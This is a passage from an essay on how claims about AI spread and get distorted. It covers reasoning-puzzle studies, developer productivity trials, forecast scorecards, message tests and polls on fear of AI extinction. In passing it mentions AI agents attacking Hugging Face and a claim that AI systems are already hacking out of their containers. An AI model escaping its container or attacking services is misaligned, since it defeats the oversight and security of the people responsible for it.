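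The rebuttal also went viral, and many people took it more seriously than its author, Lawsen, who later explained that he had written it partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes. Its objection about the river puzzle was sound, but limited space explains less of the models' failures. If each move takes about ten tokens (the pieces of text that models produce), a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, but the models were already failing at around 8 to 10.

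Researchers in Spain reran two of the puzzles and published the results as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. The models solved river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. They still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about 8 disks, even when they were allowed to solve it in stages.

Accuracy can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time would finish 8 disks without an error 77 percent of the time, 10 disks 36 percent of the time and 15 disks practically never. This wouldn't explain Apple's observation that the models wrote less on harder puzzles, which remains interesting.

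Apart from the impossible puzzles, the study was sound, but people read too much into it. It showed that several models from early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out long procedures by hand, which is a weakness in systems expected to work unsupervised. It didn't show that the models can't reason, since most people who can reason would also make a mistake writing out 1,023 moves. The claim that AI can't reason is also much harder to defend since OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

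### Developers who were slower with AI

The study that skeptics cite most often about programming came from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete. In early 2025, it recruited 16 experienced developers to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each. Tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use AI.

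The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. The gap between their belief and the measured slowdown may matter more than the slowdown itself, because much of the evidence that AI speeds up work is self-reported.

METR's study used random assignment, which makes it much stronger evidence than a survey. But it covered only 16 developers, and the plausible range for how much longer tasks took with AI was 2 to 39 percent. The developers also knew their projects so well that an AI assistant could add little to their knowledge. METR warned in its announcement that the result did not show that AI fails to speed up most developers. Many posts and headlines left out that warning and said that AI makes programmers slower.

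METR began a larger study in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that developers had come to rely on AI so much that some refused to take part if they might have to work without it. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. These were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the results probably understate how useful it is.

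Even so, the estimated effect had changed direction. Tasks took the returning developers about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less, though the uncertainty range for both estimates included no effect. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but that its data couldn't show by how much.

Two of the three faults therefore apply to the original finding. People read too much into it in 2025, and by 2026 better tools had made it out of date. It is still accurate to cite it as a result about 16 developers using the tools of early 2025.

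### A claim that held up

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which tested three companies' software for telling men from women in photographs. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, but one misclassified 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. The result spread through news stories, a popular talk and later a documentary.

Retellings often said that face recognition worked badly on black women, but the study tested how well programs guess a person's sex, which is a different task from recognizing who the person is. The broader claim still turned out to be largely right. In 2019 the American standards agency NIST tested 189 face recognition programs from around the world. Many were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two different people if the faces were Asian or African American than if they were white, although the best programs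 showed much smaller differences.

The 34.7 percent figure soon went out of date. All three companies released better versions within about a year, and a follow-up test by Buolamwini and Deborah Raji found much lower error rates for darker-skinned women.

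## Whether warnings and skeptical claims face the same pressures

Errors in famous warnings about AI usually make it look more dangerous, but some errors in skeptical claims exaggerate AI's harms and others understate its abilities. The Chilean water claim overstated a harm, while "95 percent of AI pilots fail" understated AI's usefulness. Skeptics can win attention with either kind of error, depending on whether they stress present harms or doubt AI's abilities.

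### Fear and awe, anger and ridicule

Warnings of catastrophe can draw on fear and awe. Ian Hogarth used both in his 2023 essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". Skeptics rely more on anger and ridicule. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, complains that the political left treats AI as something to hate, mock and ignore all at once.

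It isn't clear that either pair of emotions spreads better. New York Times articles that evoked anger spread about as well as those that evoked awe, and fearful words in Upworthy headlines slightly reduced clicks. Neither study measured ridicule. People's readiness to repeat threats could help spread a story about a town running out of water as much as one about a rogue AI.

Fear, awe, anger and ridicule probably distort different things. A writer who wants to frighten readers gains from a higher probability or a nearer date, and one who wants to awe them gains from a more powerful machine. Anger requires a bigger harm and somebody to blame, while ridicule requires a silly failure, such as a chatbot that can't count the r's in "strawberry". Such failures are often real, so a mocking post can be completely accurate and still mislead readers, because they take the silliest mistake as typical.

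A writer's most quotable line can also hide a more moderate view. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs in eight AI copyright cases, dismisses science-fiction scenarios as "primarily a vessel for fear". Yet in the same essay he calls it plausible that an AI could hack its way out of its container, and says this is already happening.

### What counts as news

The extinction warning is old, so it needs a new speaker or a new incident to make news. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, opens with a scene from March 2023 that could also describe September 2026, with rogue AI, worried experts and calls for a moratorium. Coxon's resignation gave the warning a new speaker.

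Skeptics have something new to cite whenever a new model disappoints people. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, some readers decided that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had been right to call AI a "normal technology". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor replied that these readers might have misunderstood them. Their argument was about how slowly society adopts even a powerful technology, so one weak model did little to support it.

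People have less incentive to share moderate views. Someone who thinks AI is no big deal has little reason to post about it, so people with strong opinions make up more of the debate. Bender and Muldowney also call it "untenable" to acknowledge AI's harms while allowing for responsible use, so a moderate speaker can expect criticism from skeptics as well as enthusiasts.

A calm argument can still spread. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, rejects both utopian and dystopian visions of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote it, say it quickly became the most influential thing either of them had done. Prospect still called it "much less hyped" than the warnings of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote "AI 2027".

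### How soon a claim can fail

Claims about what AI can't do may be proved wrong within about a year. Some warnings can never be.

| Claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI breakthroughs in mathematics are "pure fantasy" (Gary Marcus, on a July 2025 forecast) | Wrong by September 2026 |
| Language models can't compete with the best human forecasters (Robert de Neufville, 2025) | Out of date a year later |
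| AI will soon make radiologists obsolete (Geoffrey Hinton, 2016) | Wrong by 2021 |
| AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Coxon, on what AI developers believe) | Survival past 2030 won't refute "could" |

De Neufville corrected himself. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he wrote that his claim was probably true when he made it but that AI forecasters were now close to human performance. (He also works with a company that makes one.)

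Even a good correction can go out of date quickly. Marcus's February 2026 figure for the length of task that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete 80 percent of the time was 27 minutes. By April, the best figure on the same measure was three hours, according to Todd. Anyone still citing 27 minutes as the limit of AI's abilities in April was understating it more than sixfold.

Someone who warns of extinction can avoid this kind of embarrassment by making no predictions about earlier events. AI Futures Project instead made many near-term predictions in "AI 2027" and then graded them. In February 2026 it reported that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and by July its preliminary figure was about 75 percent.

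Scorecards compiled by other people can be less fair. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists forecasts from 1958 onward, beginning with a prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which took 39. Because the site includes only forecasts that failed or are still open, it can show that experts have often been overconfident, but not how often.

Most corrections of other people's claims come from opponents, such as Marcus's reply to Matt Shumer and Alex Lawsen's to Apple. Opponents have a reason to look for errors, but they look mainly for those that hurt their own side.

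In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) observe that many AI chief executives share a worldview with some of the industry's strongest critics. Both groups expect superintelligence to transform society despite any obstacles. Exaggerations of AI's power could therefore have fewer critics, because they suit both groups and leave skeptics with the strongest motive to correct them.

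### A test of messages about AI risk

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages people thought would get them to act. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI risk. The team surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025, using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, thinking of actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

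Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. People tended to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk scored lowest overall. It ranked last or second to last in most groups, and even among people aged 18 to 24 it ranked only fourth of six.

This method measures relative appeal, because each question forces people to rank one message last. Some theme would have finished last even if all 18 messages had moved everyone deeply. In the polls the paper cites, around 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and in the foundation's own survey of five countries, 57 percent were concerned about jobs. People can worry about both and still find the message about jobs a better reason to sign something.

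Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without it, the theme's average score was zero, meaning people picked its messages as best about as often as worst. A badly written message could also have lowered the score for existential risk, although that theme did poorly across many groups.

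The paper offers three explanations for the result: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and ignore dangers they can't relate to their own lives. It acknowledges that nobody has tested these explanations on AI messages. The researchers already favored the strategy the test supports, which is to campaign on jobs and children and use the resulting laws to guard against catastrophe as well. For example, mandatory safety testing could begin as a response to chatbots that harm teenagers.

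Talking about familiar harms instead doesn't guarantee accuracy. Trippenbach and colleagues note that vivid stories, such as a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, lead people to think such deaths are more common than they may be. They still recommend stories of real harms "regardless of how common they may be". A campaign built on true and important stories could still mislead people about the scale of the problem.

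### How a losing theme can go viral

Existential risk could be the least effective theme in the survey even though Coxon's thread drew 169 million views, because the survey asked what would make people act, and views don't measure that. Trippenbach and colleagues expected people to notice bold extinction messages and then dismiss them, which would produce many views and little action.

The survey also averaged everyone's reactions, while the spread of a post depends on the few people who share it. The thread got about one repost per 1,000 views. If each view came from a different person, a random sample of 1,063 viewers would include about one who reposted it. The thread could spread at that rate even if none of the others found it compelling.

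Survey respondents saw short slogans, whereas Coxon's thread came from someone who had just given up a job at Anthropic. The thread also appeared 11 months later, after AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the same survey might give a different result now.

Readership figures for AI stories also suggest that disaster attracts attention, but they are anecdotes. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* reports that a Guardian writer said his article on worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as the one on best-case scenarios. The two articles differed in more than tone, because the worst-case one also had a striking headline, a quotation about everyone on Earth dropping dead "in the same second". Hogarth said that no other story on the Financial Times website drew more readers than his essay on its publication day.

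The Guardian figures are more consistent with the survey than they seem, because they compare catastrophe with good news, whereas the survey compared it with other bad news. A story about extinction could easily draw more interest than one about cured diseases but less than one about layoffs. We also can't tell from the figures whether extinction warnings attract more readers than skeptical articles.

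### Cheerful posts that leave out the risks

People who see few extinction warnings may still get a distorted picture of AI. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 21,773 English-language items about using chatbots and similar AI for health, published from December 2022 to December 2024. The items came from news outlets, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit. Researchers selected them from an initial 62,783 by removing those that weren't about such uses.

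The tone was generally positive and became more so over time. YouTube and TikTok were the most positive, and news was the least positive, with a roughly neutral tone on average. TikTok and Reddit seldom mentioned risks. More than a quarter of TikTok videos, for instance, mentioned AI as a form of therapy, but only 3.3 percent mentioned any way it might weaken human care and support.

| Source | Average length in words | Explained how the AI generates answers |
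|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 5,452 | 31% |
| Reddit | 511 | 1.1% |
| TikTok | 276 | 0.2% |

Length probably explains part of the difference, since a 20-minute video has more time to mention a risk than a short clip. But people who get their information from short clips still don't hear about the risk.

The researchers used an AI model to identify mentions of risk, and its labels agreed only moderately well with human ones. Their sample also leaned positive because it covered the use of AI for health, and people rarely recommend a use they consider dangerous. Freethink cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13 percent concerned positive uses of AI. The two findings don't conflict, because newspaper readers and TikTok users see different material about different subjects.

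Zhou and colleagues didn't measure views or shares, so we can't tell whether cheerful posts spread further than cautious ones. Their findings could reflect only what people choose to make. But many of these posts came from ordinary users who liked the product, which shows that messages can leave out AI's risks without a lobbying campaign behind them.

### Are warnings a sales pitch?

Some critics think extinction warnings spread because they help AI companies. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues that companies seeking trillion-dollar stock offerings need to persuade investors that their product is extraordinarily powerful, and a technology that could end civilization sounds powerful. He says the risk may be real and doesn't accuse Coxon or Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of lying, but he says the warning helps to sell AI, "intentional or not".

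Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the marketing of AI back to its name. The computer scientist John McCarthy and his colleagues coined "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project, partly to appeal to their funder. Bender argues that the name still works as marketing because it makes chess programs, translation tools and chatbots sound like one technology that can do everything.

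Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction gives them a convenient way to avoid addressing harms that already exist. She finds the timing suspicious, because Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centers and classroom AI was growing. But that opposition had grown during more than three years of prominent extinction warnings, so the warnings were not very effective as a distraction.

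Coxon anticipated the charge and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." Several of his colleagues confirmed that they believed what he had said. Evidence also suggests that people in the industry held these beliefs before they had products to sell. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said in 2024 that its ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, according to Freethink. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was an early contributor. Freethink presents this influence as worrying for one small movement to have, but it also makes it less likely that the leaders invented the danger for advertising. Habryka had his own reason to say that LessWrong was very influential.

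Sincere beliefs can spread because they are useful. Investors may prefer founders who think AI will change everything, and some of those founders also think it could kill everyone. Such people can end up running the largest companies without anyone lying. But their sincerity doesn't show that their estimates are right, or that their warnings would have spread as widely if they had hurt business.

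Two facts count against the stronger claim that warnings are a deliberate sales strategy. Serazio studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, which suggests that companies choose reassuring messages when they pay for advertising. Lennard notes that AI stocks fell in the days around the September warnings. One fall could have many causes, but a successful pitch to investors should have raised prices.

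Skeptical claims have beneficiaries too. Companies that want to avoid regulation gain when people laugh at extinction warnings, and industry groups have spent millions promoting that attitude. Two days after Coxon resigned, the conservative site Townhall published Bolt (2026), *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do to This Job*, which uses Hinton's failed forecast about radiologists as evidence against "AI doomerism". But Hinton overestimated how quickly AI would replace one profession, which is weak evidence about whether people could control a much more capable system.

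Kapoor and colleagues published their essay to announce a new research organization, and the Freethink article promotes its writer's forthcoming book. Nearly everyone who speaks often about AI gains something from being heard, so a financial interest is a reason to check a claim but a poor reason to reject it.

### Which way the forecasts missed

In Todd's comparison, forecasts of AI progress were too low, some by a wide margin. They should have been too high if dramatic claims spread mainly because they exaggerate.

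| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, at a yearly rate | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
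| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on economic output or employment by now | No (most forecasters) | No |

Todd has an interest in this conclusion. In March 2025 he argued there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and many people accused him of believing company hype. But he also reports his own failures, such as having given AI a 7 percent chance of solving a famous mathematics problem by the end of 2027.

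AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives nearly the opposite impression. It tracks 11 of the most prominent public predictions, five of which had been settled by September 2026. Only one of the five came true, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other four were Hinton's claim about radiologists, Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

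The two records differ partly because of what they count. The Ledger covers famous predictions, and people tend to become famous for bold ones. It also grades each prediction against its deadline, so one that comes true six months late counts as a miss. Todd thinks someone who expected company leaders' six-month promises to take 6 to 18 months would have done well.

They also cover different subjects. Three of the Ledger's four failures were about work, whereas its one success, like most of Todd's surprises, was about performance on a test. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' argument that AI is improving quickly but people and organizations change slowly. They also see a "growing chasm" between open-ended tasks and those with answers that are easy to check. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Still, revenue and everyday use at work also beat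 expectations, so adoption hasn't been slow in every respect.

The recent record therefore supports dramatic forecasts about AI's abilities and cautious ones about jobs and the wider economy. Exaggeration may attract more attention, but it hasn't led most forecasters to overestimate what AI can do. However, Todd's figures come from surveys and forecasting panels, and popular posts may have been further off in either direction.

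None of these results tests the step in the extinction argument where people lose control of AI, and slow adoption by institutions doesn't settle it. A hospital can delay an AI tool for years by refusing to buy it, but that wouldn't stop an AI from breaking into the hospital's computers. Kapoor and colleagues don't rely on slow adoption for protection either. They call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI's dangers and want it to become central.

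## What the public comes to believe

Jacob Coxon's thread drew 169 million views, but people who see a warning may not believe it. Those who believe it may not worry, and those who worry may still care more about rent or health insurance when they vote. Pollsters ask about belief, worry and importance separately, but headline writers often mix up the answers.

In September 2026, a Politico poll asked 2,064 American adults about the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent called this "almost certain", 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. The article rounds the 63 percent total up to "about two-thirds". Landymore (2026) covered the poll under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, but people who rate a risk as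 moderate are not necessarily terrified. The previous spring, YouGov (2026) had asked 1,099 adults to pick any words that described how they felt about advances in AI, and 54 percent chose "cautious", 47 percent "concerned" and 23 percent "scared".

### What five headlines can change

Many critics say extinction warnings distract people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about either extinction, present harms or AI's benefits, while others read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the tone would be the same across subjects. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely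 various outcomes were within ten years and how big their impact would be.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. An asterisk marks changes that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the large number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
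| AI could cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Only the −0.42 result suggests distraction, but it narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. If anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more willing to believe that AI could cause present harms too.

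The experiments showed participants headlines only once, while real audiences may hear extinction warnings for years. Participants could also rate both dangers 8 out of 10 without having to choose between them, but newspapers have limited front-page space. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but doesn't show what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

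In the University of Zurich's press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that people are "much more worried" about present risks. The ratings in the June experiment measured something slightly different from worry. Participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than apocalyptic ones, and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of the two about equally.

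### An hour at Harvard

A live event might persuade people more than a few headlines. In March 2026, about 180 people at Harvard heard Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue for 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation with him, and the audience then asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

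Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent didn't change their answer. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and the mean is calculated from the middle of each. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, which makes the change look larger than it was. It moved up one range, from "40–60%" to "60–80%".

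People who knew little about the subject beforehand moved most, by 12 points on average. Those who had heard or read a lot about it moved 3 points. Two of the ten self-described experts moved down and none moved up, but that is too small a group to show a trend.

This audience isn't representative of the public. Its members had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their estimates started at 50 percent, whereas the median AI researcher had answered 5 percent to a similar question. The Harvard question also included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised the audience's estimates.

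Many attendees gave higher numbers after the event, but without a control group, the survey can't show how much of the rise came from the arguments. Some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, though the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If unconvinced listeners were more likely to skip the second, the rise among the 89 who answered both would be larger than the rise in the whole group. Kestin and Soares could have ruled out some of these explanations by randomly assigning half the volunteers to a different lecture.

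Neither the headlines nor the event changed people's views much. An increase of 0.25 on a five-point scale is about 6 percent of the scale's range, and the Harvard mean rose about 6 points out of 100, though the scales and audiences were too different for a close comparison. Even a much larger change would show only that people were persuaded, not whether their beliefs had become more accurate.

### Likely but not important

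The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues.

A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues, so only about 2 percent thought extinction likely and included AI. Roughly 7 percent of the voters who thought extinction likely ranked AI in their top two, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. The figures are rounded, so the true gap could be somewhat larger or zero. Either way, thinking that AI will probably end humanity had surprisingly little to do with treating it as a leading political issue.

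Somebody could care deeply about AI and still rank it third, so "don't care" is too strong. Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll for The Argument, think the danger remains theoretical for voters who don't see AI affecting their own lives. Other polls fit that explanation. In April 2026, 61 percent of Americans told YouGov that AI would affect society a lot, but only 19 percent expected it to affect their own lives a lot. The gap is similar for jobs: in March, 70 percent told Quinnipiac University (2026) that AI would reduce job opportunities, but Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their own jobs obsolete.

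Some people may also agree with a poll statement about extinction without thinking much about it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 survey by Yahoo News and YouGov in which 53 percent of adults thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. In the same survey, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. These results need not conflict, because a chatbot can be useful today even if its successors are dangerous, and one person giving it up would not noticeably reduce the danger. The blog, however, treats them as a puzzle about what such a belief does to people.

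The September warnings did not make AI a top priority for voters. Seven weeks after Coxon's thread, Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top concerns. This is consistent with the Seismic Foundation's test, in which extinction was the least compelling of six reasons to act on AI.

### Before and after the September warnings

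In March and September 2026, before and after the warnings, Quinnipiac University asked Americans whether AI would do more good or more harm in their daily lives. In the second poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 53 percent expected more harm than good. The university called this "little changed" from March, despite Coxon's thread and days of television coverage in between.

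People could have become more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about daily life. In the September poll, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Several earlier polls asked more narrowly whether people were concerned that AI would *cause* the end of the human race. YouGov asked this in April 2023 and again that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a similar survey from late 2024, and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives figures by ideology for 2026.

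| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| September 2026 | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned, so by 2026 worry had risen sharply among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives. Comparing only those two years misses the dip in between. The polls also can't show whether the rise came before or after Coxon's thread.

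In March 2026, YouGov asked a different question, and 41 percent said they were concerned that *a technology* would end the human race. AI is a technology, so in principle no more people should have been concerned about AI than about technology in general. Both September figures are above 41 percent, which suggests that worry grew between March and September. But naming AI may have been enough to raise the numbers, because it brings a specific danger to mind.

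Wording affects belief questions even more. In polls, 53 percent of Americans took extinction seriously in October 2025, 27 percent in June 2026 and 63 percent in September 2026. These swings probably reflect differences between the polls rather than changes in belief. The first two polls asked different groups whether AI was "likely" to end humanity, while the September figure includes everyone who saw at least a moderate risk. A person who puts the chance at 10 percent could honestly call extinction unlikely and the risk moderate.

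"Concerned" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that a person expects extinction or that they think extinction would be terrible, however unlikely. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable polling on AI is rare, which makes it easy to find two poll results that seem to show a surge in fear.

### A cascade or a public already angry

In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how a danger can come to dominate public debate through an "availability cascade". People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. Each time somebody mentions a danger, it becomes easier to recall and seems more plausible, so more people mention it. Social pressure adds to this, because people who doubt a popular warning may keep quiet to avoid looking callous or foolish.

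None of these steps depends on whether the danger is real. Lichtenberg, who applies the idea to Coxon's thread, points out that a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one. It could bring attention to a real danger that people had ignored for years. Reaching more people therefore doesn't make Coxon's claim more credible than similar warnings.

A simple model of the related "information cascade" shows why numbers can mean so little. Suppose everyone in a large crowd has a private hunch that is right with probability $p$, and they announce their opinions one at a time. Each person weighs their own hunch against what earlier speakers said, and tosses a coin if the evidence is balanced. If the first two speakers agree, the third has reason to join them whatever their own hunch, and so does everyone afterward. If the first two disagree, their opinions cancel out and the process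 starts again. The chance that the crowd settles on the right answer is

$$\frac{p(1+p)}{p(1+p)+(1-p)(2-p)}$$

With $p = 0.6$, this is 63 percent, however large the crowd is. A secret ballot of the same crowd would almost certainly give the right answer, because each vote would add new information, whereas later speakers in a cascade add none.

Lichtenberg's other explanation is that anger about data centers had already made the public suspicious of AI. Polls provide good evidence of the anger. From February to March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49 percent of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, 21 percent supported them and 30 percent were neutral. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports that 65 percent opposed local AI data centers in Quinnipiac's March poll. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*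 (Jones, 2026) reports that by May seven in ten were opposed, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed. These figures may exaggerate how fast opposition grew, because people can choose "neutral" only if a poll offers it.

Suspicion went beyond data centers. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026. By May, 71 percent told YouGov (2026) that AI was developing too fast. All this happened before Coxon resigned, and general pessimism barely changed between March and September. That pattern fits a public that was already suspicious better than it fits a cascade that began in September.

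But suspicion alone can't explain the timing. Opposition to data centers was already widespread in July, when AI company employees published their letter about slowing development. According to Lichtenberg, the letter did not get the immediate political response from both parties that Coxon's thread got two months later. A small difference, such as which accounts repost a message first, can start a cascade, so a cascade could explain why the thread got that response when a similar warning hadn't.

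Neither explanation easily accounts for the split between liberals and conservatives. If repetition alone made extinction seem plausible, worry should have risen among conservatives too, unless they heard the warning less often or from people they distrusted. President Trump had dismissed the warning, and social pressure among his supporters may have discouraged worry. Still, 60 percent of Trump voters in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters.

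Lichtenberg thinks the two explanations can work together, since a cascade starts more easily in a suspicious public. To tell them apart, a pollster would have needed to ask the same people about extinction just before and just after September 8, and ask what they thought of data centers. If worry had risen equally among supporters and opponents of data centers, repetition would be the better explanation.

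### What people believe about the facts

People can worry about AI without being misinformed, so to find out whether the public has its facts wrong, pollsters have to ask about something with a known answer. YouGov came close in April 2026, when it asked how AI compared with professionals in various jobs and how it would compare in ten years.

| Task | AI better now | AI worse now | AI better in ten years | AI worse in ten years |
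|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 19% | 45% | 20% |
| Creating software | 34% | 24% | 37% | 23% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 39% | 28% | 33% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 38% | 31% | 34% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 54% | 22% | 41% |

The answers about the present are hard to judge as right or wrong because "scientific research" covers everything from proving theorems to running a laboratory, and AI is much better at some of it than at the rest. The forecasts are more revealing, because people expected little to change in a decade. Only 28 percent thought AI would be better than professionals at scientific research by 2036, 2 points more than thought it already was. Five months later, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. On this evidence, the public underrates AI's progress, even after years of hype from AI companies.

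This is also evidence against the idea that people fear extinction because they accept the whole argument for it. That argument starts from AI that outperforms the best human minds, and most respondents didn't expect this within ten years, at least in science. Some may expect it later, and others may have a different danger in mind. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents doing so on their own.

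In the Politico poll, about half of respondents said that AI leaders who warn of extinction genuinely believe it, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. The leaders' sincerity can also be partly checked, and the public is closer to the evidence than commentators who dismiss the warnings as a sales pitch, at least when the warnings come from people like Coxon's colleagues.

The polls measure concern about water use but not knowledge of it. Americans who opposed local data centers in Quinnipiac's March poll mainly cited electricity costs, water use and noise. Those who cited water may have read that every email uses a bottle of it, or they may know that their town's supply is tight in summer. A pollster could test their knowledge by asking how much water one chatbot prompt uses, with "a few drops" and "a bottle" among the answers. Asking what chance of extinction the typical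 AI researcher gives would show whether people overestimate or underestimate how alarmed experts are.

### Who sees false claims

Research on political news suggests that outright falsehoods reach fewer people than their share counts imply. *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg et al., 2019) matched more than 16,000 Twitter accounts to voter records and found that 1 percent of these users accounted for 80 percent of exposure to fake news sources. Eady and colleagues (2023) found that exposure to Russia's influence campaign on Twitter during the same election was similarly concentrated, and they found no meaningful link between seeing those posts and changes in attitudes or voting.

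The same may be true of fabricated stories about AI, but many of the errors about AI reached people through ordinary news, so readers didn't have to seek out unreliable websites to see them. The Washington Post published the claim about a bottle of water per email, Fortune published the 95 percent failure rate, and the BBC published the blackmail headline.

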